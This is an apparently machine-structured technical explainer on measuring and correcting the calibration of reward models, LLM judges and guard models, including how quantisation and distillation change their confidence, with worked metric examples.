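# Calibration of reward models and automated judges, and how compression changes it

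## Reward models, automated judges and how they are compressed

Reward models and automated judges are AI systems that evaluate the output of other AI systems. Companies that build language models use them where human evaluation would be too slow or expensive, to score answers during training, pick the best of several candidate answers, clean training data and block harmful text before a user sees it. Each decision comes with a probability, the evaluator's confidence, which engineers can read directly or calculate. An evaluator is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Because evaluators run so often, engineers compress them, mostly by storing their weights in fewer bits. Compression can change both the decisions and the confidence.

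### Reward models, judges and guard models

A reward model gives a response a numerical score meant to track human preference or correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which developers add a small linear layer to an existing language model to turn its last hidden state (its internal representation of the text so far) into a single number. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one, until the better answers tend to get higher scores. An outcome reward model is instead trained on single answers labelled right or wrong, so its output converts directly into a probability of correctness. A pairwise reward model takes both answers together and returns one number for how strongly one is preferred over the other.

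A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict or grade on another model's output. A widely copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the model to compare two answers impartially, ignore their length and order, write a short explanation and finish with a letter for A, B or a tie. Many newer judges produce a long chain of reasoning before the verdict, which helps a great deal on hard material. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an evaluator can detect small differences in content when the worse answer has the more appealing style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong reward model of its time, ranked 46.6% of the pairs correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge,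 ranked 78.9% correctly. Reasoning judges need far more computation, because a reward model's score takes about as much as generating one token (a word or piece of a word), while Xu and colleagues estimate that a reasoning judge's verdict often takes more than 1,000 tokens.

The line between reward models and judges is blurry. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, which writes criteria and a critique and then grades each response from 1 to 10. They call it a generative reward model, but by the definitions above it is a judge. For confidence, the practical difference is that a scalar reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. A generative model can write a different critique each time and reach a different grade, and Liu and colleagues add up the grades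 from several samples to get a finer score.

A guard model is a judge trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early one, *Llama Guard*, at Meta by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on examples sorted by a taxonomy of risks. The Qwen Team (2025), in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. An operator can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe. *PGuard* (2026) describes separate safety classifiers like these as external guardrails, in contrast to native ones, which draw a safety signal from inside the model they protect.

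### Where the scores and verdicts go

Reward models were first used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Judges and guard models can also provide the scores. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard this way to make a model safer.

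Best-of-N selection needs no training. A system samples N responses to one prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Developers also use evaluators to filter training data, keeping the examples that score well. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) point out in *The Vulnerability Window* that in all of these roles only the resulting decision matters downstream, and nobody looks at the score itself.

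Guard models act on live traffic. They can block a prompt before it reaches the main model or block the response afterwards. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks text token by token, so it can cut off a response partway through. Instead of blocking or allowing a case, a system can also escalate it to a stronger model or a person. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) notes that guard models already make such choices at scale. To identify which cases are doubtful enough to escalate, a system needs a confidence estimate for each one.

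### Confidence from a reward model

A reward model's score is not a probability, but a difference between two scores can become one. The usual route is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at A's share of the total strength. With $p = e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score, this gives

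$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second step divides top and bottom by $e^{s_A}$. The difference $m = s_A - s_B$ is the margin. The reward model decides for A if the margin is positive and for B if it is negative, and its confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, which works out to $\sigma(|m|)$. It can never fall below 50%.

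If a reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 0.9, the margin is 1.2 and its confidence in A is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the margin or the confidence. Doubling both scores keeps A ahead but raises the margin to 2.4 and the confidence to about 92%. Two reward models can therefore agree on every decision and differ widely in confidence.

The training objective gives some reason to take the 77% at face value. Developers train these models by minimising the penalty $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})$, averaged over the training pairs. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the human label favours A and 1.46 if it favours B. When people disagree about a pair, the average penalty is lowest if the model's probability for A equals the share of people who choose A, so a model that fits its training data well will be roughly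 calibrated on that data. Training does not ensure calibration on prompts of a different kind.

Two limits follow from the formula. First, scores for different prompts are not comparable. As Xu and colleagues stress, adding any constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, so an answer that scores 2.1 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 0.9 on another. Confidence therefore applies to a comparison between answers, not to a single score. Second, the probability is an estimate of which answer human labellers would prefer. A reward model could be perfectly calibrated to those preferences and still be overconfident on a benchmark that checks which answer is mathematically correct.

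### Confidence from a judge

A judge has no score head, and researchers get its confidence in three different ways.

The most direct measure of a judge's confidence is the probability of its verdict token. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine the probabilities. A judge's margin is the difference between the logits for its two possible verdicts, which for a guard model are "safe" and "unsafe". The sigmoid function converts this margin into a confidence, just as it does for a reward model. Judges are sensitive to the order of the answers, so Shewale and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the two margins. If the margin in favour of an answer is 1.4 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.8 and the confidence is 69%, compared with 80% from the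 first order alone.

This method requires access to the logits, which commercial services do not always provide, and it fits poorly with judges that reason at length. By the time such a judge reaches its verdict token, its written reasoning has usually determined the verdict. The token probability then measures how well the verdict follows from that one chain of reasoning, and does not account for the chance that another chain would have led to a different verdict. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, consider single-token calibration methods inapplicable to reasoning judges because these judges' answers span many tokens.

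Another way to get a judge's confidence is to prompt it for a percentage along with its verdict. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the percentage as text, and ordinary training does not tie it to how often such verdicts are correct.

The remaining method is agreement over repeated samples. The operator runs the same comparison several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of runs that reach the majority verdict as the confidence, so seven out of ten for A means 70%. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and settled on 10. They estimated that such methods typically add 10 to 20 times the computation of a single run. With ten runs, the confidence can only move in steps of ten points. A more serious problem is that agreement measures stability rather than correctness. A judge that always favours the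 longer answer will reach the same verdict in all ten runs, even when the longer answer is worse. The method is also a poor fit for judges run at a sampling temperature of 0, which users often choose to remove randomness and get steadier ratings. All ten runs then tend to agree, and the confidence stays at 100% whatever the question.

The three methods can each give a different number for the same verdict, so a claim that a judge is well or badly calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the method.

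### When calibration matters

Suppose a company runs a judge on 10,000 comparisons a day. It accepts verdicts with at least 90% confidence and has a person review the rest. Each day, 7,000 verdicts meet the threshold, with an average confidence of 95%. If the judge is calibrated, about 350 of those are wrong, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable. If the judge is overconfident and only 85% of those verdicts are correct, 1,050 errors go unreviewed. Underconfidence is a milder problem because it only makes people spend time on cases that the judge would have got right. Researchers measure such mismatches with metrics such as the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of decisions with similar confidence.

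Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so doubling every score leaves the same response on top. An extremely overconfident reward model can therefore still be excellent at selecting responses.

Unless the training algorithm rescales rewards first, the size of reward margins matters in RLHF, even though nobody reads the margins as probabilities. The optimiser maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the model drifts further.

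Escalation does not always need calibration either. A company with a fixed budget can send the most doubtful tenth of its cases to a stronger model, which only requires ranking the cases correctly. Xu and colleagues built a similar router. Their pairwise reward model produces an uncertainty value that starts at 1 and grows with distance from the training data, so it is not a probability. Pairs above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which acts as the judge. Sending every pair to it raised accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on pairs of answers, and from 68.0% to 88.1% on RM-Bench. When only some pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues found that choosing them by uncertainty worked better than choosing the same number at random.

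In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) describe a system that lets the user choose a level of agreement with human raters and guarantees that level for the verdicts it accepts. It accepts a judge's verdict only if the judge's confidence is high enough to meet that level, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The cascade, which included models as cheap as Mistral-7B, guaranteed more than 80% and still judged almost 80% of the cases. Setting the confidence threshold requires calibration, because one has to know how often verdicts at a given confidence agree with human raters. Radharapu and colleagues point out that a method can be good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

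### Fewer bits per weight

A language model consists of billions of learned numbers called weights. Developers normally store each weight in 16 bits, in a format called BF16, so a reward model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, typically 4, which shrinks the same model to a little over 4 gigabytes. This saving is useful for evaluators because they are run so many times. Best-of-64 selection, for example, requires 64 scores for each prompt.

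Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The simplest scheme, round-to-nearest or INT4-RTN, spaces them evenly. It splits the weights into groups (of 128 in the experiments of Shewale and colleagues), picks one scale for each group, divides each weight by the scale and rounds to a whole number. To use the model, the software multiplies the whole numbers by the scale again. One version of the rule appears in Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, who allow whole numbers from −8 to 7 and set the scale to the largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. For a group of four weights whose largest is 0.75, the scale is 0.1:

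| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Whole number stored | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7 (8 is out of range) | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

Suppose these four weights are the entire scoring layer of a toy reward model, which receives answer A as (1, 2, 1, 3) and answer B as (0, 0, 2.5, 0). With the original weights, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.35, so A wins narrowly. With the rounded weights, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.25, so B wins. If A had been ahead by a full point, the same rounding errors would have changed the model's confidence but not its decision. Real reward models have such errors in many layers, and 4-bit storage does change some of their decisions.

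Groups are kept small because of outliers. If the first weight were 7.5 instead of 0.75, the scale would be 1 and the other three weights would round to zero.

The alternatives to INT4-RTN place the 16 levels differently or round more carefully. FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format whose levels are closer together near zero. NF4 spaces its levels to suit a bell-shaped distribution, which trained weights roughly follow, so that each level gets a similar share of the weights. Both come with the software library bitsandbytes. Shewale and colleagues note that the library's 4-bit loading uses FP4 by default, so NF4 must be set explicitly.

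GPTQ and AWQ both use sample texts to keep the model's outputs close to the originals when rounding its weights. GPTQ runs the texts through the model and rounds each layer's weights step by step, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. AWQ uses the texts to find the weights that are multiplied by large values, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Neither method takes into account which answer wins a comparison, so a small output error can still flip a decision with a narrow margin.

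### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parts of a model, and distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. Fedorov and colleagues combined both with quantisation to fit a guard model on a phone. They began with Llama 3.2 1B, a language model that occupies 2.8 gigabytes. They cut it from 16 layers to 12 by dropping the layers that changed their input least, then narrowed the remaining layers, which reduced the model to 2.1 gigabytes. Storing most of the weights in 4 bits reduced it to 0.9 gigabytes, and doing the same to the table that represents the vocabulary reduced it to 0.5. For most of the weights, they kept training the model with the rounding applied so that the weights could adapt to it, whereas INT4-RTN and GPTQ round the weights of a finished model. Because a guard model outputs very few distinct words, they kept the output connections for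 only 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the final model occupies 0.4 gigabytes.

To repair the damage, the small model was trained to match the logits of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard (version 2 in one part of the paper, version 3 in another). It was then compared with larger models on false-positive rate and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Both measures depend only on the models' verdicts, so they don't show how compression changed the small model's confidence.

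Distillation can also use the teacher's labels instead of its logits. The Qwen Team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct errors in the training labels for Qwen3Guard. The choice between labels and logits could matter for calibration. A teacher that gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and one that gives it 99% produce the same label, so only a student trained on logits can learn the difference.

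### Another meaning of "calibration"

Papers on quantisation use "calibration data" to mean the sample texts that methods like GPTQ and AWQ run through the model. Shewale and colleagues, for instance, "calibrated" GPTQ on 512 pairs of chat responses and 1,200 pairs from a set of school mathematics problems. This is unrelated to whether judgements made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, so a judge quantised this way can still be badly overconfident. Calling a quantiser's texts "sample data" and reserving "calibration" for the agreement between confidence and accuracy distinguishes the two. Papers on pruning and guard models use the word in other ways. Fedorov and colleagues describe calibrating the measure that determines which layers to cut, and *PGuard* describes calibrating the threshold above which text counts as unsafe.

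## Measuring calibration, and separating correct from incorrect predictions

Compression can change a judge's confidence in its verdicts without changing the verdicts themselves. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, while its quantised copy assigns them 95% and 5%. Both choose the same answer, so their accuracy is the same, but a system that escalates doubtful cases would escalate the original's answer and accept the copy's. Detecting such a change, and deciding whether it is harmful, requires comparing confidence with outcomes.

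Every measure below uses a judge's $n$ decisions. Decision $i$ has a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy $a$ is the average of the $y_i$.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Almost every decision has a different confidence value, so researchers group decisions into bins, such as 0.80 to 0.85, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

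*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used these diagrams to compare two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The average confidence of an old 5-layer network was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. The paper also included histograms of the confidence values, because a reliability diagram does not show how many decisions are in each bin, and a wide gap in a bin of ten decisions may be due to chance.

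The expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number. With $B$ bins, where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ decisions,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{conf}_b$ and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. If 600 of 1,000 decisions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 have confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.72, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.038$. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.05.

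The absolute value removes the direction of the error. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for their overconfident 110-layer network. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, measured 17.4% for ConvMixer, a newer image classifier, which was mainly underconfident. To recover the direction, they drop the absolute value from the formula. The bins then cancel out, leaving the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy:

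$$g = \bar{c} - a.$$

In the example with 1,000 decisions, the signed gap is $0.6 \times 0.05 - 0.4 \times 0.02 = +0.022$. Computing it requires no bins, but overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls a signed gap of zero "global balance" and notes that this is a strictly weaker condition than calibration.

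Two judges can both have an ECE of zero and still differ in how well their confidence separates correct decisions from errors. Suppose each makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. Judge A has confidence 0.98 in 750 decisions, of which 735 are right, and 0.66 in the other 250, of which 165 are right. Judge B has confidence 0.90 in every decision. Both are perfectly calibrated, since $735/750 = 0.98$, $165/250 = 0.66$ and $900/1000 = 0.90$. If a person reviews every decision with confidence below 0.95, they review 250 of judge A's decisions, which include 85 of its 100 errors. Judge B's decisions all have the same confidence, so any threshold sends either all of them to review or none.

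### How bins and labels distort the estimate

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Researchers often use 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. A judge with two possible verdicts never has a confidence below 0.5, so it uses only eight bins, and the top one runs from 0.933 to 1. Suppose a judge has confidence 0.94 in 500 decisions, of which 99% are right, and 0.99 in another 500, of which 94% are right. Both groups fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.965, so the ECE is zero. With bins narrow enough to separate the two groups, it is 0.05. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, found that most confidence values of their image classifiers fell into one or two of the 15 bins, so they switched to 100 bins.

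Narrow bins have the opposite problem. In a bin with 25 decisions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about 5 points on average. ECE counts these deviations in either direction as calibration error, so even a perfectly calibrated judge gets a positive ECE on a finite test set.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how large this bias is in practice. They took the real predictions of 176 two-class models for tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they could compute the true calibration error exactly. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high on 88% of the resulting datasets, and the median estimate was 1.33 times the true value. These models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and noise matters most when the true error is this small.

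Their own estimator, V-ECE, predicts the direction of each error instead of using bins. It fits a recalibration function (a rule for correcting confidence) on four fifths of the data, then uses it to predict whether the confidence in each remaining decision is too high or too low. The estimator adds $c_i - y_i$ if the prediction is "too high" and $y_i - c_i$ if it is "too low", then averages over all decisions. Wrong predictions lower the total, so on average the result cannot exceed the true calibration error. On the benchmark, the median estimate was 84% of the true value. Binned ECE was still better at ranking two-class models by calibration, because an upward bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order.

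Binning by confidence also mixes a judge's two verdicts. Suppose a guard model gives 500 "safe" and 500 "unsafe" verdicts, all with confidence 0.90, and 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 82% of the "unsafe" ones are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the ECE is zero, although the confidence is off by 8 points for each kind of verdict. Computing ECE separately for each kind reveals these errors.

Wrong labels cause a different distortion. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's decisions, a true accuracy of $r$ appears as

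$$r(1-\varepsilon) + (1-r)\varepsilon.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, a set of decisions that is 98% correct appears 88.4% correct, while a set that is 60% correct appears 58% correct. A judge calibrated against the true labels therefore looks overconfident, mostly at high confidence.

Disagreement between people can have the opposite effect, making a calibrated judge look underconfident. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that estimates the preference of a randomly chosen person should have confidence 0.70 in A. But many benchmarks store only the majority's choice, so the judge is marked correct every time despite its confidence of 0.70. A judge's ECE therefore depends on what the labels represent as well as on how many there are.

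### Brier score, negative log-likelihood and AUROC

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) assign a penalty to each decision and need no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL. Both are strictly proper, which means that reporting any probability other than the true one makes the expected score worse. ECE is not strictly proper, because a judge that could assign different probabilities to easy and hard cases could instead report its overall accuracy every time and still have an ECE of zero. The Brier score and NLL penalise this loss of information. Judge A has a Brier score of 0.071 and an NLL of 0.234, against 0.090 and 0.325 for judge B.

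The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) differ most on confident errors. A wrong decision at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the NLL sum. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still about 1, its maximum, but the NLL penalty doubles to 9.2. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate the NLL, and a single error makes it infinite if the software has rounded the confidence to 1.

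Neither score measures calibration alone. A judge's Brier score can improve because the judge makes fewer errors, even if its confidence becomes less reliable. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network whose error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while its NLL got worse. They concluded that the network was learning to classify better at the expense of accurate probabilities.

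AUROC measures only whether correct decisions tend to have higher confidence than errors. It takes every pair of one correct and one incorrect decision, and counts a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\,n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For judge A, a random correct decision has the higher confidence in 69.4% of pairs and ties in 27.8%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Every pair ties for judge B, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

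AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so squeezing all of judge A's values into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 without changing their order would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC at 0.83. Papers on guard models also often use AUROC to measure how well a score separates unsafe text from safe text, which differs from how well confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

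### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score becomes more informative when split into calibration error and remaining uncertainty. Take a group of decisions that all have confidence $c$ and of which a share $r$ are right. The right decisions each have a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ and the wrong ones $c^2$, so the group's average is

$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = (c-r)^2 + r(1-r).$$

Averaging over all groups gives the formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021):

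$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,r_k(1-r_k)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the two parts calibration loss and refinement loss. The calibration error here uses squared gaps, so it differs from the ECE. The split is exact only if all decisions in a group have the same confidence.

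Judges A and B have no calibration error, so their Brier scores, 0.0708 and 0.09, consist entirely of remaining uncertainty. If judge B keeps its decisions but has 0.97 confidence in every one, its Brier score rises to 0.0949. Only 0.0049 of that ($0.07^2$) is calibration error, even though the judge is clearly overconfident, and the other 0.09 is remaining uncertainty.

An older version of the split, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) attributes to a 1973 paper by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, has three parts. The Brier score equals the uncertainty minus the resolution plus the calibration error. The uncertainty, $a(1-a)$, is the score a judge would get by always giving its overall accuracy $a$ as its confidence, and the resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Both judges have an uncertainty of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Judge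 A has a resolution of $0.75 \times 0.08^2 + 0.25 \times 0.24^2 = 0.0192$, which accounts for all of its advantage over judge B. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score, including NLL, splits in this way.

Some of the remaining uncertainty may be avoidable. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide it into uncertainty due to information missing from the model's score and uncertainty that no score based on the same input could remove. In their example, an event has probability 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, and a model predicts 0.5 for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from treating the two kinds of input alike and 0.09 is unavoidable.

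### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Engineers can correct calibration error without changing the model. They collect labelled decisions that the model was not trained on, use them to fit a correction to the confidence values, and apply that correction to new decisions.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by one positive number $T$. For a reward model or a judge with two verdicts, this means dividing the margin:

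$$c' = \sigma(|m|/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the labelled decisions. No decision changes, because dividing a margin by a positive number keeps its sign. If judge B has confidence 0.97 on every decision, all its margins have size 3.48, and $T = 1.58$ reduces them to 2.20, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. Ao and colleagues stress that an underconfident model needs a $T$ below 1, although people often assume that $T$ should be above 1.

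Platt scaling adds a shift. For a guard model whose margin $m$ is positive for "unsafe", the new probability of "unsafe" is

$$p' = \sigma(wm + b),$$

with $w$ and $b$ fitted on the labelled decisions. The shift can correct a model that leans towards one verdict, but it can also change decisions. With $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.2 and the verdict changes to "safe". For pairs of answers that a judge sees in both orders, the labels A and B are arbitrary and there is no reason for a shift. Platt scaling without the shift is temperature scaling with $T = 1/w$.

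Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, and fits a step function by least squares. If three equally large groups, in order of confidence, have accuracies of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.80, it merges the first two and gives them both a confidence of 0.69. It can correct patterns of miscalibration that a single temperature cannot, but it needs more data and gives the same confidence to some decisions that previously had different ones.

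Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. On a two-class test with movie reviews, which is closer to a judge's task, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7%. Both methods slightly increased ECE on a set of news articles where it was already below 1%. These results may not hold if new decisions differ from the ones used for fitting.

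None of these methods can turn judge B into judge A, because judge B's confidence is the same for every decision and any function of that confidence is also constant. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a correction based on the score alone can reduce calibration error but cannot recover information that the score does not contain.

### The split by correctness

Someone worried about confident errors can group decisions by outcome instead of by confidence. Let $E$ be the confidence on errors (the average $c_i$ over wrong decisions) and $D$ the doubt when correct (the average $1-c_i$ over right decisions). The average confidence combines the two groups:

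$$\bar{c} = (1-a)E + a(1-D).$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the signed gap:

$$\underbrace{\bar{c}-a}_{\text{signed gap}} = \underbrace{(1-a)E}_{\text{error term}} - \underbrace{aD}_{\text{doubt term}}.$$

Wenger and colleagues proved that ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of this difference:

$$\bigl|(1-a)E-aD\bigr| \le \mathrm{ECE}.$$

The signed gap averages the differences between confidence and accuracy, so positive and negative differences cancel, while ECE averages their absolute values. The two have the same magnitude if every difference has the same sign.

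Wenger and colleagues call $E$ "overconfidence" and $D$ "underconfidence". These names are easy to misread, because both terms are positive for almost any calibrated judge, so a positive value is not by itself an error. In a calibrated group with confidence $c$, a share $1-c$ of the decisions are wrong and each adds $c$ to the error term, while a share $c$ are right and each adds $1-c$ to the doubt term. The group therefore contributes $c(1-c)$ to each term, which is also its remaining uncertainty in the Brier score. Both contributions are zero only if the judge is always right and always fully confident. A judge with two verdicts cannot have an $E$ below 0.5.

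Judge A's confidence on errors is $(15 \times 0.98 + 85 \times 0.66)/100 = 0.708$, so its error term is $0.1 \times 0.708 = 0.0708$. Its doubt when correct is about 0.079, and multiplying by 0.9 gives a doubt term that is also 0.0708. Judge B's confidence on errors is 0.90, and both of its terms are 0.09. Judge B is more confident on errors because it has the same 0.90 confidence in every prediction, not because it is overconfident.

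If judge B's confidence is always 0.97, the error term becomes $0.1 \times 0.97 = 0.097$ and the doubt term becomes $0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.027$. Their difference, 0.07, is both the signed gap and the ECE. Overconfidence makes the error term larger than the doubt term, while poor separation of correct and incorrect decisions raises both together.

The sum of the terms is a poor measure of calibration. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) proposes a training loss that equals this sum when written with absolute differences, on the grounds that correct decisions should have high confidence and wrong ones low. For judge B, the sum is 0.18 at the calibrated confidence of 0.90, 0.124 at 0.97 and 0.10 at 1.00. Minimising it would therefore make judge B completely certain even though it is wrong a tenth of the time. The loss makes more sense when there is new evidence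 about which decisions are wrong. The paper's method gets such evidence by checking whether a classifier's predictions stay the same when an image is rotated or its colours change.

Confidence on errors, $E$, depends on which errors a model makes, so it can fall when the model gets worse. If compression left judge A's 100 errors unchanged and added 50 new ones at confidence 0.55, $E$ would fall from 0.71 to 0.66. This matters when researchers compare quantised models' confidence on right and wrong answers, or count a guard model's errors above a confidence threshold. Wrong labels can raise $E$ without any change in the judge. If 5% of judge A's labels were wrong at random, 45 of its correct decisions would count as errors, most of them highly confident, and $E$ would rise to 0.78.

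### The split by confidence level

Berta and colleagues use a different split, into confidence levels that are too high and levels that are too low. If $r(c)$ is the true accuracy of decisions with confidence $c$, the two parts are

$$\text{overconfident part} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(c-r(c),\,0)\bigr], \qquad \text{underconfident part} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(r(c)-c,\,0)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all decisions. Their sum is exactly the calibration error (the value that ECE estimates), and their difference is the signed gap. Unlike the error and doubt terms, both parts are zero for a calibrated judge.

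A third judge, Judge C, makes 500 decisions with confidence 0.95, and 85% of them are right. It makes another 500 with confidence 0.65, and 75% of those are right. It is overconfident by 10 points on the first 500 and underconfident by 10 points on the other 500.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B at 0.97 | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
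| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | +0.07 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Brier score | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.168 |
| Error term | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.153 |
| Doubt term | 0.071 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.153 |
| Overconfident part | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Judge C has the largest calibration error in the table, but its error and doubt terms are equal, as they would be for a calibrated judge. Only the split by confidence level shows that it is miscalibrated. But that split gives judges A and B the same two zeros, even though one of them is much less confident when it is wrong.

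Splitting predictions by correctness shows how confident the judge is when it is wrong and how far its confidence falls short of 100% when it is right. An operator can compute this from simple averages, without bins. Splitting them by confidence level shows whether a given confidence is too high or too low for how often such decisions are right. An engineer needs to know this before correcting the confidence, but it requires estimating the true accuracy at every level, which brings the difficulties of bins and small samples.

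## Scalar reward models: calibration on RewardBench and under distribution shift

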